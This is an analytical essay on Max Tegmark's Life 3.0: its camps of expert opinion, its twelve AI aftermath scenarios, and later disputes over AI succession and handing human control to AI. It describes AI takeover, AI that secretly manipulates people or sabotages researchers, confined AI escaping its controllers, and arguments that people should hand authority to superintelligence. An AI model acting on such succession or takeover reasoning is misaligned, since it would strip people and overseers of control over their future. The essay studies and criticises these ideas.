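# Max Tegmark on AI succession: the camps and scenarios of Life 3.0 and his later criticism

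## The three camps in Life 3.0

AI succession is the replacement of humanity by artificial intelligence as the leading form of intelligent life, whether by force or by consent. Some people think it is centuries away, some dread it, and some, whom later writers call successionists, think it would be good or fitting. Max Tegmark, a Swedish-born physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a well-known classification of expert opinion on advanced AI in *Life 3.0: Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In 2014 he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology.

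In chapter 1, Tegmark divides the experts into digital utopians, techno-skeptics and the beneficial-AI movement. The division suits the question he was pressing in 2017, whether to start AI safety research right away. It is less suited to the question of succession, because it sorts people by what they expect and how much they worry, which don't show whether they want humans to survive.

### The stages of life

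The book's title comes from a ranking in the same chapter. Tegmark defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, which is broad enough to include machines. He ranks forms of life by how much of themselves they can design.

- Life 1.0 evolves both its hardware and its software. A bacterium swims toward sugar because its DNA fixes that behavior, and it never learns another.
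- Life 2.0 evolves its hardware but designs much of its software, meaning the knowledge and skills that a brain acquires by learning. Humans are the example. Tegmark puts the information in a person's synapses at about 100 terabytes and the information in DNA at about one gigabyte, so nobody could be born speaking perfect English.
- Life 3.0 designs its hardware as well. It does not yet exist on Earth.

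The boundaries are fuzzy, as Tegmark admits. He would put mice at 1.1, and humans with pacemakers and artificial knees at 2.1.

People who could rebuild their own brains at will would count as Life 3.0, but Tegmark expects it to come out of progress in AI. He calls it life's "final upgrade". That wording ranks machines above bacteria and people in a single sequence, which makes succession look like the next stage of natural history before anyone has argued for it. A reviewer in New Left Review objected to the ranking, arguing that Tegmark takes the complete separation of hardware and software from today's computers and applies it to living things. The objection weakens his picture of the brain more than it weakens the ranking, which he could restate without computer terms, by how much a creature can change through learning and how much through engineering.

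Chapter 1 also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to accomplish any cognitive task at least as well as humans, and superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level. Neither definition mentions a body or consciousness.

### Two questions, four positions

Tegmark thinks that most disputes about AGI mix up the question of when it will arrive, if ever, with the question of whether it will be good for humanity. In figure 1.2, he places the three camps and a fourth position according to their answers to both questions.

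Digital utopians hold that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if we let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. Tegmark's main example is Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. He also names the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) inspired a generation of utopians; the inventor Ray Kurzweil; and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Tegmark reports that most utopians think human-level AGI might come within twenty to a hundred years.

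Techno-skeptics think it is silly to worry about superhuman AGI now because it is so hard to build that it will take hundreds of years. Andrew Ng, who had recently been chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Rodney Brooks, the former MIT professor behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark in 2014 that he was 100% sure AGI would not come in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%, Brooks answered, "No wimpy 99%." A lifetime is much shorter than hundreds of years, so even in 2017 it was not clear that Ng and Brooks held the view that defines their camp.

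Members of the beneficial-AI movement think that superhuman AGI is a real possibility this century and that a good outcome is possible but not guaranteed. They argue that safety research improves the odds and should start early, because some of the problems may take decades to solve. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, made this case to Tegmark in a Paris café in June 2014. Members need not expect a disaster. Tegmark compares safety research to home insurance, which people buy without believing that their house will burn down.

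The movement took shape at a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The organizers banned the press and chose the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Participants agreed on an open letter that urged the field to aim for beneficial rather than undirected intelligence, and more than eight thousand people later signed it. The AI researchers there disagreed about when human-level AGI would arrive. In a poll, their median guess for an even chance of it was 2055, but some guessed hundreds of years or more.

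The fourth position belongs to the Luddites, who are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI. Tegmark includes them in the figure but names no representative and gives them no section of their own. Elsewhere in the chapter, "Luddite" is an insult that mainstream researchers used against anyone who brought up risk. Tegmark resisted the label for himself in a 2017 VICE interview, *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence Is Not Real*, where he described his concern as the kind of safety engineering that got astronauts to the moon. He called halting technology altogether "a suicide recipe", since an asteroid or a supervolcano would eventually wipe us out.

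### Page and Musk in Napa Valley

Tegmark introduces digital utopianism through an argument he watched between Larry Page and Elon Musk. On July 18, 2015, Musk and his then wife Talulah gave a party in Napa Valley. Over dinner, Page and Tegmark discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. After cocktails, Page and Musk began debating the future of AI, and they continued into the small hours as more onlookers gathered.

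Page argued that life ought to spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it could do so only in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future and that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking for details, such as why Page was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon rather than carbon.

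This account comes from a single witness, Tegmark, whose research program Musk had pledged to fund that January, and "digital utopianism" is Tegmark's own label. But he is generous to Page, whom he calls the view's most influential exponent. In his telling, Musk asked whether the things humans value would survive, and Page questioned whether humans were the right group to ask about. Better forecasts would not have settled that disagreement or helped either man persuade the other.

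Page's remark about consciousness also deserves more attention than it gets in the anecdote. Tegmark agrees that consciousness is irrelevant to AI *risk*, since a driverless car that hits you does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. But he opens chapter 1 by declaring that a universe without awareness would be a gigantic waste of space. If he is right, consciousness matters greatly to whether succession could be good. A galaxy full of intelligent machines that feel nothing would fulfil Page's hope of spreading digital life but be worthless by Tegmark's standard.

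### Four people who are hard to place

Someone who expects AGI in several centuries and would welcome being replaced by it can fit two of Tegmark's camps. His timeline makes him a techno-skeptic, and he may well find present worries silly. But he can also be a digital utopian, because Tegmark's definition of that camp contains no date. Tegmark's remark about twenty to a hundred years describes what most utopians happen to think. Classifying this person only by his timeline would leave out that he welcomes replacement, which is the one thing Musk would have wanted to know about him.

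The camp of someone who expects AGI soon and expects disaster depends on whether she thinks research could avert it. If she does, she belongs to the pessimistic end of the beneficial-AI movement. If she is sure that nothing will help and wants the work stopped, she fits the caption's description of a Luddite, however much she knows about AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom chapter 1 lists among the few independent thinkers who studied AI risk before it was respectable, has moved across nearly the whole figure. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him as saying around 1998 that reaching the Singularity, the runaway improvement of machine intelligence, as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life". By 2001 he was writing a technical agenda for friendly AI, and in 2023 he wrote in *TIME* that "we need to shut it all down". His reasons in 1998 already included human suffering. His forecast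 seems to be what changed, and the figure shows that kind of change well.

Someone who wants safety research so that our successors will be worthy of replacing us belongs to the beneficial-AI movement if he expects AGI this century and thinks a good outcome needs work. He agrees with the utopians about which outcome would be good, but not that it is nearly certain. The classification puts him in the same camp as Musk, though the outcome he is working toward may have no people in it. The two could even work together for a while, since both need to know how to give a machine goals that it will keep. Tegmark's definition of friendly AI, superintelligence whose goals are aligned with ours, does not separate them either, because our goals could include being succeeded.

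Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, both warns of the danger of AI and builds it. In October 2026 he told an audience of economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok to expect rapid change. In his introduction to the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that we are in the early stages of the singularity, and that he is both a narrator of AI progress and an agent behind it, trying to be clear about "my own culpability". His beliefs put him in the beneficial-AI movement. The figure has no axis for what people do, so it would also put someone there who shared those beliefs but considered Clark's job indefensible.

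The welcoming skeptic and the seeker of worthy successors are both hard to classify because the caption's phrase "a good thing for humanity" can mean two things. If "humanity" means living people and their children, Page's case for digital life in the galaxy does not answer the question. If it also includes minds we build that carry on from us, human extinction might count as a success. Page is most naturally classed as an optimist under the wider meaning, while Musk's challenge depends on the narrower one.

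Predicting that AI will replace humans is also different from wanting it to. The host of an Info-Tech Research Group podcast introduced the economist Robin Hanson, who attended the Puerto Rico conference, as thinking it inevitable that AI replaces humans, "almost certainly as a species". Someone who believes that could welcome the outcome or dread it. The difference matters in practice. Qureshi, summarizing another podcast, reports a guest's complaint that safety policy is hard to advance while prominent people cannot agree that humans should stay in control.

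### Two earlier maps

Tegmark credits part of figure 1.2 to the blogger Tim Urban, whose 2015 chart on Wait But Why combined the same two questions. Urban put over three quarters of the experts he had read about into two areas of the chart. Those in Confident Corner, represented by Kurzweil, were convinced that superintelligence would turn out well. Those on Anxious Avenue, including Yudkowsky, thought very good and very bad outcomes were both plausible. Two other areas, Panicked Prairie and Hopeless Hills, were closer to the bad end.

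Urban was more explicit than Tegmark that a "good" outcome included human survival. Borrowing from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he pictured every species on a balance beam, with extinction on one side and species immortality on the other, and asked which way superintelligence would make us fall. He also observed that Confident Corner wanted the same outcome as the other camps but was more confident of reaching it. That hardly describes Page, who wanted something that a person on Anxious Avenue might count as losing. Urban's scale is also hard to apply to Kurzweil, who expected superintelligence to share our values "because it will be us".

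In *The Artilect War*, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis divides people differently, by whether they think humanity should build "artilects", machines with trillions of trillions of times human mental capacity. Cosmists want to build them because they see humans as a stepping stone to a higher form of being, and they think economic and military rivalry will make the project hard to stop anyway. Terrans object that artilects might come to see us as pests, and that Cosmists have no right to gamble with everyone else's lives. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves, which Terrans consider little better. De Garis predicts that the dispute will end in a war that kills billions. His scheme is older than either chart; *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) was already comparing it with Moravec's picture of the future.

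De Garis used to end his talks with a vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe out humanity. He writes that the result was usually between 60/40 and 40/60. A show of hands among people who came to hear about artilects is poor evidence about the public, but the question is good because voters must make a choice that figure 1.2 leaves out. The welcoming skeptic is clearly a Cosmist, whatever his timeline. But the vote has no option for Tegmark's middle ground, so someone who would build superintelligence only once it was safe, or only if it stayed under human control, has no good way to vote.

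### The camps since 2017

Of the three camps, the techno-skeptics have found their position the hardest to defend over the past decade. Chapter 1 defines that position as the view that superhuman AI is hundreds of years away and we don't need to think about it now. Skeptics now have to reconcile this view with AI systems that do research. Clark told his readers that in 2026 AI began to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. Genewein (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in *What comes after AGI?* that the step from AGI to superintelligence is moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

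Ng does not defend it in that form. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*, he said in February 2026 that AGI, which he defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive, was decades away. He has also proposed a stricter test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, in which a judge devises an experience that the AI does not see in advance. This is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. The article also raises the concern that hype will inflate an investment bubble and that its collapse will set the field back.

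Ng still dismisses the danger. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that in September he accused the industry of stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, and recalls his 2023 estimate that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century. If AGI is "decades away" but arrives well within the century, odds that low must reflect confidence that it will not kill us, rather than its remoteness. Ng originally thought the problem was too far off to matter. On these numbers he is now closer to the utopians' forecast, though nothing suggests that he shares their wish for digital successors.

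Brooks gives no date for AGI itself. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, he kept to his forecast that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048, and one with a six-year-old's understanding of other people no earlier than 2050. He thinks forecasters go "outrageously wrong" by jumping between different time scales. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he allows ten to twenty years just for a new research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration.

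Brooks's record on language models is mixed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) takes credit for predicting that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but admits he had no idea it would be large language models. He still thinks they are prone to confabulation and need constraints, though he grants that coding assistants have made real progress. Much of his caution concerns robot hands, legs and cluttered homes, where he has decades of experience. But AGI in Tegmark's sense requires only cognitive tasks, and a machine could meet that definition without being able to help anyone out of bed, so slow progress in robotics is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

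Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a newer form of digital utopianism that developed on Twitter from late 2022. Its founding account argued that intelligence must move to "non-biological substrates" to reach the stars, which is nearly the same argument Page made by the pool. Justen describes how investors then spread a milder version, mostly about deregulation, which survives in the technology wing of the American right. Many people who repeat accelerationist slogans may have no view on succession.

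The beneficial-AI movement gained the most influence of the three camps, but its members, who agreed that AI was dangerous, then split over whether to build it. In March 2023 an open letter from Tegmark's institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Yudkowsky replied that a pause was not enough. That same year Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

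These views clash over Anthropic, which seven senior staff left OpenAI to found in 2021, reportedly over safety. According to Justen, its defenders say that only a company at the frontier can do the alignment research that advanced systems need, shame its rivals into better commitments, and warn governments from the inside. Critics close to Yudkowsky see it as another company racing to build what it says it fears, and call that hypocritical. The defense depends on a cautious competitor slowing or improving the race more than it speeds it up, a question on which nobody in Puerto Rico had needed to take a position.

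The group photograph from that conference, printed in chapter 1, shows how recent the division is. It includes Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, Musk, and Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI. Yudkowsky, who had introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major investor in 2010, is also in it, with his ally Nate Soares. Soares was still talking about extinction when he featured in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Lately the people building AI have begun to sound like Yudkowsky and Soares. Amodei, Altman and Musk, who were all still building AI, were backing calls to slow it down by September 2026, as Samrat X and Sharma (2026) observed in *The men building AI want us to fear it*.

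## The twelve aftermath scenarios

The three camps don't cover what people want, which Tegmark takes up in chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*. He ends chapter 4 by arguing that we should ask what ought to happen with AI, and that "What will happen?" is the wrong question. That question would make sense if a superior civilization were on its way from space, since we might have no influence over it, but we would be building this one ourselves. Chapter 5 opens with seven questions, and he suggests that readers jot down their answers and revisit them at the end.

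1. Should superintelligence exist?
2. Should humans go on existing, become cyborgs, upload their minds into computers, or give way to something else?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should we maximize good experiences, minimize suffering, or leave this to sort itself out?
6. Should life spread into the cosmos?
7. Should a civilization strive for a purpose you sympathize with, or is it enough that future beings seem content, even if their goals look banal to you?

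To help readers answer, he describes twelve long-term futures, the aftermath scenarios. Chapter 5 supports the following answers on superintelligence, human survival and control.

| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Humans? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | AI |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | AI, in secret |
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Yes | AIs, within property rights |
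| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | AI |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, except over building superintelligence |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Whichever humans confine the AI |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AI |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AI |
| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state |
| Reversion | No longer | Yes | Humans |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

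AI replaces humanity in the conquerors and descendants scenarios, and in the zookeeper scenario it keeps a few people as a curiosity. In the other nine, AI does not initially replace humanity, though several could still end that way.

### Free superintelligence

In the benevolent dictator scenario, a single superintelligence runs the world for human benefit. It works from a subtle definition of flourishing, as its makers had the foresight not to have it maximize reported happiness, which it could do by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It has got rid of poverty, disease and nearly all crime. It divides Earth into sectors for different tastes, such as a knowledge sector, a hedonistic sector, many religious sectors and a prison. It forbids people in every sector to harm one another, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence, and each sector adds local rules. Everyone wears a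 bracelet or implant through which the AI can watch, punish, sedate or execute them.

Tegmark says that anyone who suffers in this world does so by choice, but one of his own examples casts doubt on this. If two women fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison, the AI lets them choose between going to jail and leaving forever, never to see their friends there again. Other people resent the limits on having children or are outraged by what happens in other sectors. Many find life pleasant but meaningless. The AI has already made every discovery and will supply any improvement on request, so human science is only a pastime.

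By definition, most people in this scenario think the dictatorship is a good thing. But Tegmark says that those who want more freedom keep quiet, because challenging the AI would be suicidal. Only the AI could tell how much of the approval is sincere.

A protector god also tries to make people happy, but it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It intervenes in ways that look like luck. Tegmark imagines it giving Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or giving people ideas for inventions in their sleep. To stay hidden, it must let some preventable suffering happen, and it can share only technology that humans could plausibly have invented. People feel that they control their destiny, which Tegmark says makes them happier, but the AI decides how much control they have.

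The libertarian utopia has many superintelligences, whose only law is private property. Machines have some zones to themselves and share others with humans, cyborgs and uploads. In the human-only zones, people have banned machines of human-level intelligence or above and the sale of property to non-humans. Most landowners in the mixed zones have sold AIs a little land in return for a permanent income. Tegmark objects that property rights do not prevent misery, because a psychopath could legally torture an uploaded copy of his enemy. He also asks why machines that need nothing from humans would keep respecting human property. Kurzweil expects them to respect us for having created them. Tegmark replies that we use birth control to thwart the goals of the DNA that created us.

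This utopia could end in human extinction without anyone breaking the law. The AIs could run persuasive political campaigns for land sales in the human-only zones, where even a committed Luddite might sell to save a sick child. Birthrates could also fall among people who are educated, entertained and busy, as they have in Japan and Germany, and Tegmark thinks this could drive humans extinct within a few millennia. AIs would then replace humans through people's voluntary choices, though nobody would have been asked to agree to the overall outcome.

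### Confined superintelligence

Humans might instead confine a superintelligence and use what it invents. Tegmark believes some researchers aim for this enslaved-god scenario by default. He quotes Tom Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who said in 2015, "Machines are our slaves."

How well this scenario goes depends on who controls the AI. Its controllers could use it to end disease and poverty, or to have themselves treated as gods. If rival groups each have an AI, the group that thinks its own is stronger will be tempted to strike first, and the weaker group will be tempted to relax confinement to win. Even without rivals, a group that wants to be safe from the AI's tricks can use only inventions it understands well enough to build on its own, so the more it fears a breakout, the less it gains. If the AI breaks out, people will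 be living with a free superintelligence, whether or not anyone designed it to be friendly.

The controllers would also need a government that stayed wise for thousands of years. A single leader is efficient but can become corrupt, while too much decentralization leads to bureaucracy and fragmentation. Leaders who are open enough to learn can also be manipulated, including by the AI. Tegmark calls the Catholic Church the only organization to have survived for two millennia, and notes that some people think it has changed too little and others too much.

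Confinement could also harm the AI itself if it is conscious, since it might spend an eternity obeying inferior minds. Its makers might design it to enjoy the work or to have no emotions. They might also let it build a virtual world for its own pleasure, though it would then have a motive to break out and get more computing power. Tegmark's most extreme option is to build only "zombie" AIs, which have no experiences. That would solve the moral problem while the AI stayed confined. But if it escaped and killed everyone, no one would be left to experience anything, which Tegmark considers arguably the worst scenario imaginable.

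### Preventing superintelligence

Tegmark takes the egalitarian utopia from Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*. Nobody in it has built superintelligence. People have abolished property, robots make goods from free designs, and everyone receives a guaranteed income. Tegmark objects that people treat fairly intelligent robots as slaves, and that the novel never explains why humans still do the inventing. He also doubts this society could last, because Vertebrane, the novel's network of brain implants, might become superintelligent. Some users already live almost entirely in virtual reality. If they uploaded their minds, they could keep expanding them until they set off an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement speeds up the next.

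A gatekeeper could prevent this. Tegmark credits the idea to his colleague Anthony Aguirre: a superintelligence whose one goal is to stop anyone from building another while interfering as little as necessary. It might first spread the message that human self-determination is precious. If researchers carried on, it would discourage them, then distract them, and finally sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. Otherwise people would run their own affairs, with help from robots slightly less intelligent than themselves.

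The gatekeeper should appeal to someone who fears replacement but does not want to live under a dictator, human or artificial. Tegmark expects critics to object that it would stop technological progress forever. If spreading through the cosmos takes superintelligence, we might never leave the Solar System. The gatekeeper would also let people cause great suffering or drive themselves extinct, since neither would create a rival superintelligence.

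Its makers would need a superintelligence that keeps its goal while it redesigns itself, so they would have to solve much of the problem it is meant to spare everyone else. The goal is at least simpler than human flourishing, but "as little as necessary" leaves a great deal to the AI's judgment and apparently allows it to erase a scientist's memory. If the makers made a mistake, nobody could build a second superintelligence to correct the first.

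In the 1984 scenario, humans themselves prevent superintelligence, through a global surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research and lasts for millennia. Freethinkers survive only by keeping their ideas to themselves. Tegmark thinks that broadly giving up a technology would require such a state, and he counts the loss of everything superintelligence could provide among the scenario's drawbacks.

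Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, the Future of Life Institute's one-line summaries of the twelve, describes reversion as a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. The return is violent in chapter 5, where an engineered pandemic cuts the world's population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows any science or technology. Robots then raze the cities, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys the last robots along with the AI that controls them. Creating this world without superintelligence therefore requires an obedient superintelligence first. Tegmark objects that reversion would be temporary. It might last more than a thousand years, but people would eventually either rebuild advanced technology or die out.

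In the self-destruction scenario, humans drive themselves extinct before anyone builds superintelligence. Tegmark's main example is accidental nuclear war, whose annual probability he thinks is very probably higher than one in a thousand. Even at one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such war in 10,000 years would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. Most scientists guess that some people would survive a nuclear war, but Tegmark thinks deliberate doomsday devices, such as hydrogen bombs encased in cobalt, would make extinction more likely.

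### What readers said they wanted

Tegmark reports that his friends and colleagues did not agree at all on the best scenario, and that people who liked one usually disliked something about it. He also surveyed the public, and *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) gives the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, and which of the twelve societies they preferred. The institute planned to keep updating its charts of the results. Tegmark's commentary does not single out a favorite.

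The respondents volunteered, presumably because they had come across the book or the institute, so even a sample this large cannot show how common any preference is among the public. It could show which preferences go together, for instance whether people who want superintelligence also want humans in charge of it. The wording may also have affected the answers. Before the question about superintelligence, respondents read that everything we love about civilization is arguably the product of intelligence, and only then read about the worry that machines might end up controlling us. The survey also referred them to Conn's summaries, so someone could have chosen reversion without learning about the pandemic.

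A national US poll that the institute released in October 2025 is better evidence about the public, though it asked about policy instead of ideal societies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That condition rules out a benevolent dictator, because nobody could control it, though it might be safe. Only 5% supported the existing unregulated development. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but that figure would count anyone undecided as an opponent. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 49% of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years.

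### The dispute over handing control to AI

In November 2026 people in the AI industry were arguing about something close to the benevolent dictator scenario. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a big AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence and was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her sense that such views are common there is weak evidence. But she also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who favors letting a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once we are satisfied that it is fully aligned. Teslo asks how we could ever establish that, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

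Two weeks later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, and that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational once it is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters. The argument is weaker for government than for driving, because nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, while much of politics is disagreement about goals.

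Mills also describes an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that promised a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase mixes two of Tegmark's scenarios, because if the god were in a box, the people who controlled the box would be the rulers.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considers handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but has mixed views about letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. So he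 rejects the benevolent dictator scenario even if the AI works as intended.

Axios stood by Mills's report. Amodei's denial doesn't refute what she wrote about his employees, and her article quotes him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where they make worse decisions. She also quotes him as wanting to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, which fits his distinction only if those decisions count as tasks. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the two men's stated positions are close.

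It may be hard to delegate tasks to AI without also delegating governance. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. People could then hold every public office and delegate only tasks, yet be unable to tell whether the AI was doing what they wanted.

### Scenario lists as a method

Harari's world doesn't match any of the twelve scenarios. It is closest to the enslaved god scenario, except that the controllers no longer understand what they control. Tegmark says that his list is not exhaustive and that many of the scenarios lack detail. He chose them to cover the main hopes and fears in the literature, and he does not estimate how likely any of them is.

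*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares ways of thinking about what AI may bring. Avin finds that books by experts in one discipline offer good arguments but tend to predict badly, so Tegmark may have been wise not to assign probabilities to his scenarios. Avin also warns against focusing only on utopias and dystopias. Tegmark avoids this fairly well, since he finds serious faults even in the scenarios with "utopia" in their names.

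But Tegmark wrote all twelve himself, so the people in them do only what he thought of. Avin recommends role-play, in which people take opposing sides and see what strategies emerge. His survey led to an exercise of this kind called Intelligence Rising. For example, two teams that each held an enslaved god could show whether the weaker team really does cut corners.

Without probabilities, a favorite scenario is also a poor guide to what to aim for. Someone who likes the egalitarian utopia best but agrees with Tegmark that it would probably lead to superintelligence might do better to work toward a gatekeeper.

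## Conquerors, descendants and zookeeper

In the conquerors scenario, AI kills everyone, and nobody agreed to it. In the descendants scenario, AI phases humans out over generations, and the last of them die believing that worthy heirs will carry on their values. In the zookeeper scenario, AI keeps some humans captive without asking for their consent, and they know what has become of them. What the AIs do with the rest of the universe could be the same in all three scenarios.

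### Conquerors

Tegmark says a conquering AI's reasons might be too complicated for us to understand, but he suggests some simple ones. It might see humans as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. Even if it didn't mind humans themselves, it might feel threatened by our keeping thousands of hydrogen bombs on hair-trigger alert, or disapprove of how many other species we are wiping out. It might also decide not to take chances with us because too many people would fight an AI takeover.

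To explain why we might not see this coming, he imagines elephants 100,000 years ago discussing whether the newly evolved humans could ever kill them all. The elephants might see no motive, since they don't threaten humans and would hardly guess that humans would carve tusks into status symbols even when plastic was cheaper and worked better. They also wouldn't see how such small, weak animals could do it, because they know nothing of bullets or poisoned water. Humans have since driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct. Tegmark concludes that a conflict with a far more intelligent AI would be a slaughter, unlike the wars that people win in the *Terminator* films. But humans never set out to exterminate elephants, so the comparison mainly shows that a species can disappear because of someone else's minor tastes.

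Some people are so angry about how humans treat one another and other animals that they hope a more intelligent and deserving form of life will replace us. Tegmark illustrates this with Agent Smith, the AI in *The Matrix* who calls humanity a disease. Tegmark replies that our replacements might be no better. Conquering us would show that they were more powerful, but it wouldn't make them more ethical, and people now associate the idea that might makes right with fascism. This is a good answer to anyone who infers merit from victory, but not to someone who wants a particular successor because it would be kinder than we are.

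Conquerors might have worthy goals or banal ones. The standard example of a banal goal is that of the paper-clip maximizer, which Bostrom described in 2003. It is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it kills humans without malice because it needs their atoms. Bostrom used a deliberately silly example to argue that intelligence, in the sense of skill at achieving goals, does not determine what the goals are. Tegmark adds that programs compete in tournaments of losing chess, where the aim is to lose, and are about as smart as programs that play to win.

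He adapts a second example from Moravec's *Mind Children*. Humans receive a radio message from an alien civilization and run the computer program it contains. The program is a self-improving AI, and no human knows its ultimate goal. It takes over the world, covers the planets with factories, and builds a shell around the Sun. The shell captures all the Sun's energy to power antennas the size of the solar system. The last humans die convinced that the AI is at least doing something magnificent. But the antennas only rebroadcast the radio message, which somebody wrote billions of years ago as a sick joke.

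The radio message is the more useful example for judging succession, because its victims admire what replaces them. They can see that the AI is a brilliant engineer, but they cannot judge from its skill whether its project is worth anything. They die with much the same consolation as people in the descendants scenario, although theirs is false.

### Moravec's case for descendants

Moravec thought we should welcome being replaced by machines we create. Tegmark quotes his prediction in *Mind Children* that we will benefit from their labor for a while, until they leave to seek their fortunes and we, "their aged parents, silently fade away". In Tegmark's scenario based on this idea, AIs offer every human an adorable robotic child, who learns from its parents, adopts their values and makes them feel proud and loved. A global one-child policy gradually reduces the human population, while the AIs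 treat people so well that they feel they are the most fortunate generation ever.

The case for this future has four premises:

1. Parents accept that abler children will outlive them.
2. These AIs are our children in the sense that matters.
3. The change kills and wrongs nobody.
4. What the AIs go on to do is valuable.

Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but accepting human extinction goes further. Tegmark gives the favorable version of the argument, in which everyone we know will be gone one day anyway, so the only change is in what our descendants are like. But a mother who is proud of her gifted daughter may still not want everyone else's families to end.

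Many parents in the scenario would also have a human child. Tegmark thinks the robot and human children might grow up like a baby and a puppy today, with the human child in the puppy's place. The baby and the puppy are equally cute at first, but the parents soon take the puppy less seriously, and it ends up on a leash. A parent who would be happy to be outdone by one child might still mind seeing the other treated this way.

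### Are the AIs our children?

Moravec bases his answer on culture. In passages from *Mind Children* collected by organism.earth, he observes that humans now depend on a growing body of knowledge stored outside our genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass this culture on without us. They are our progeny because they inherit it. But he also writes that they will have "usurped" the human race, and that our DNA will have lost the evolutionary race.

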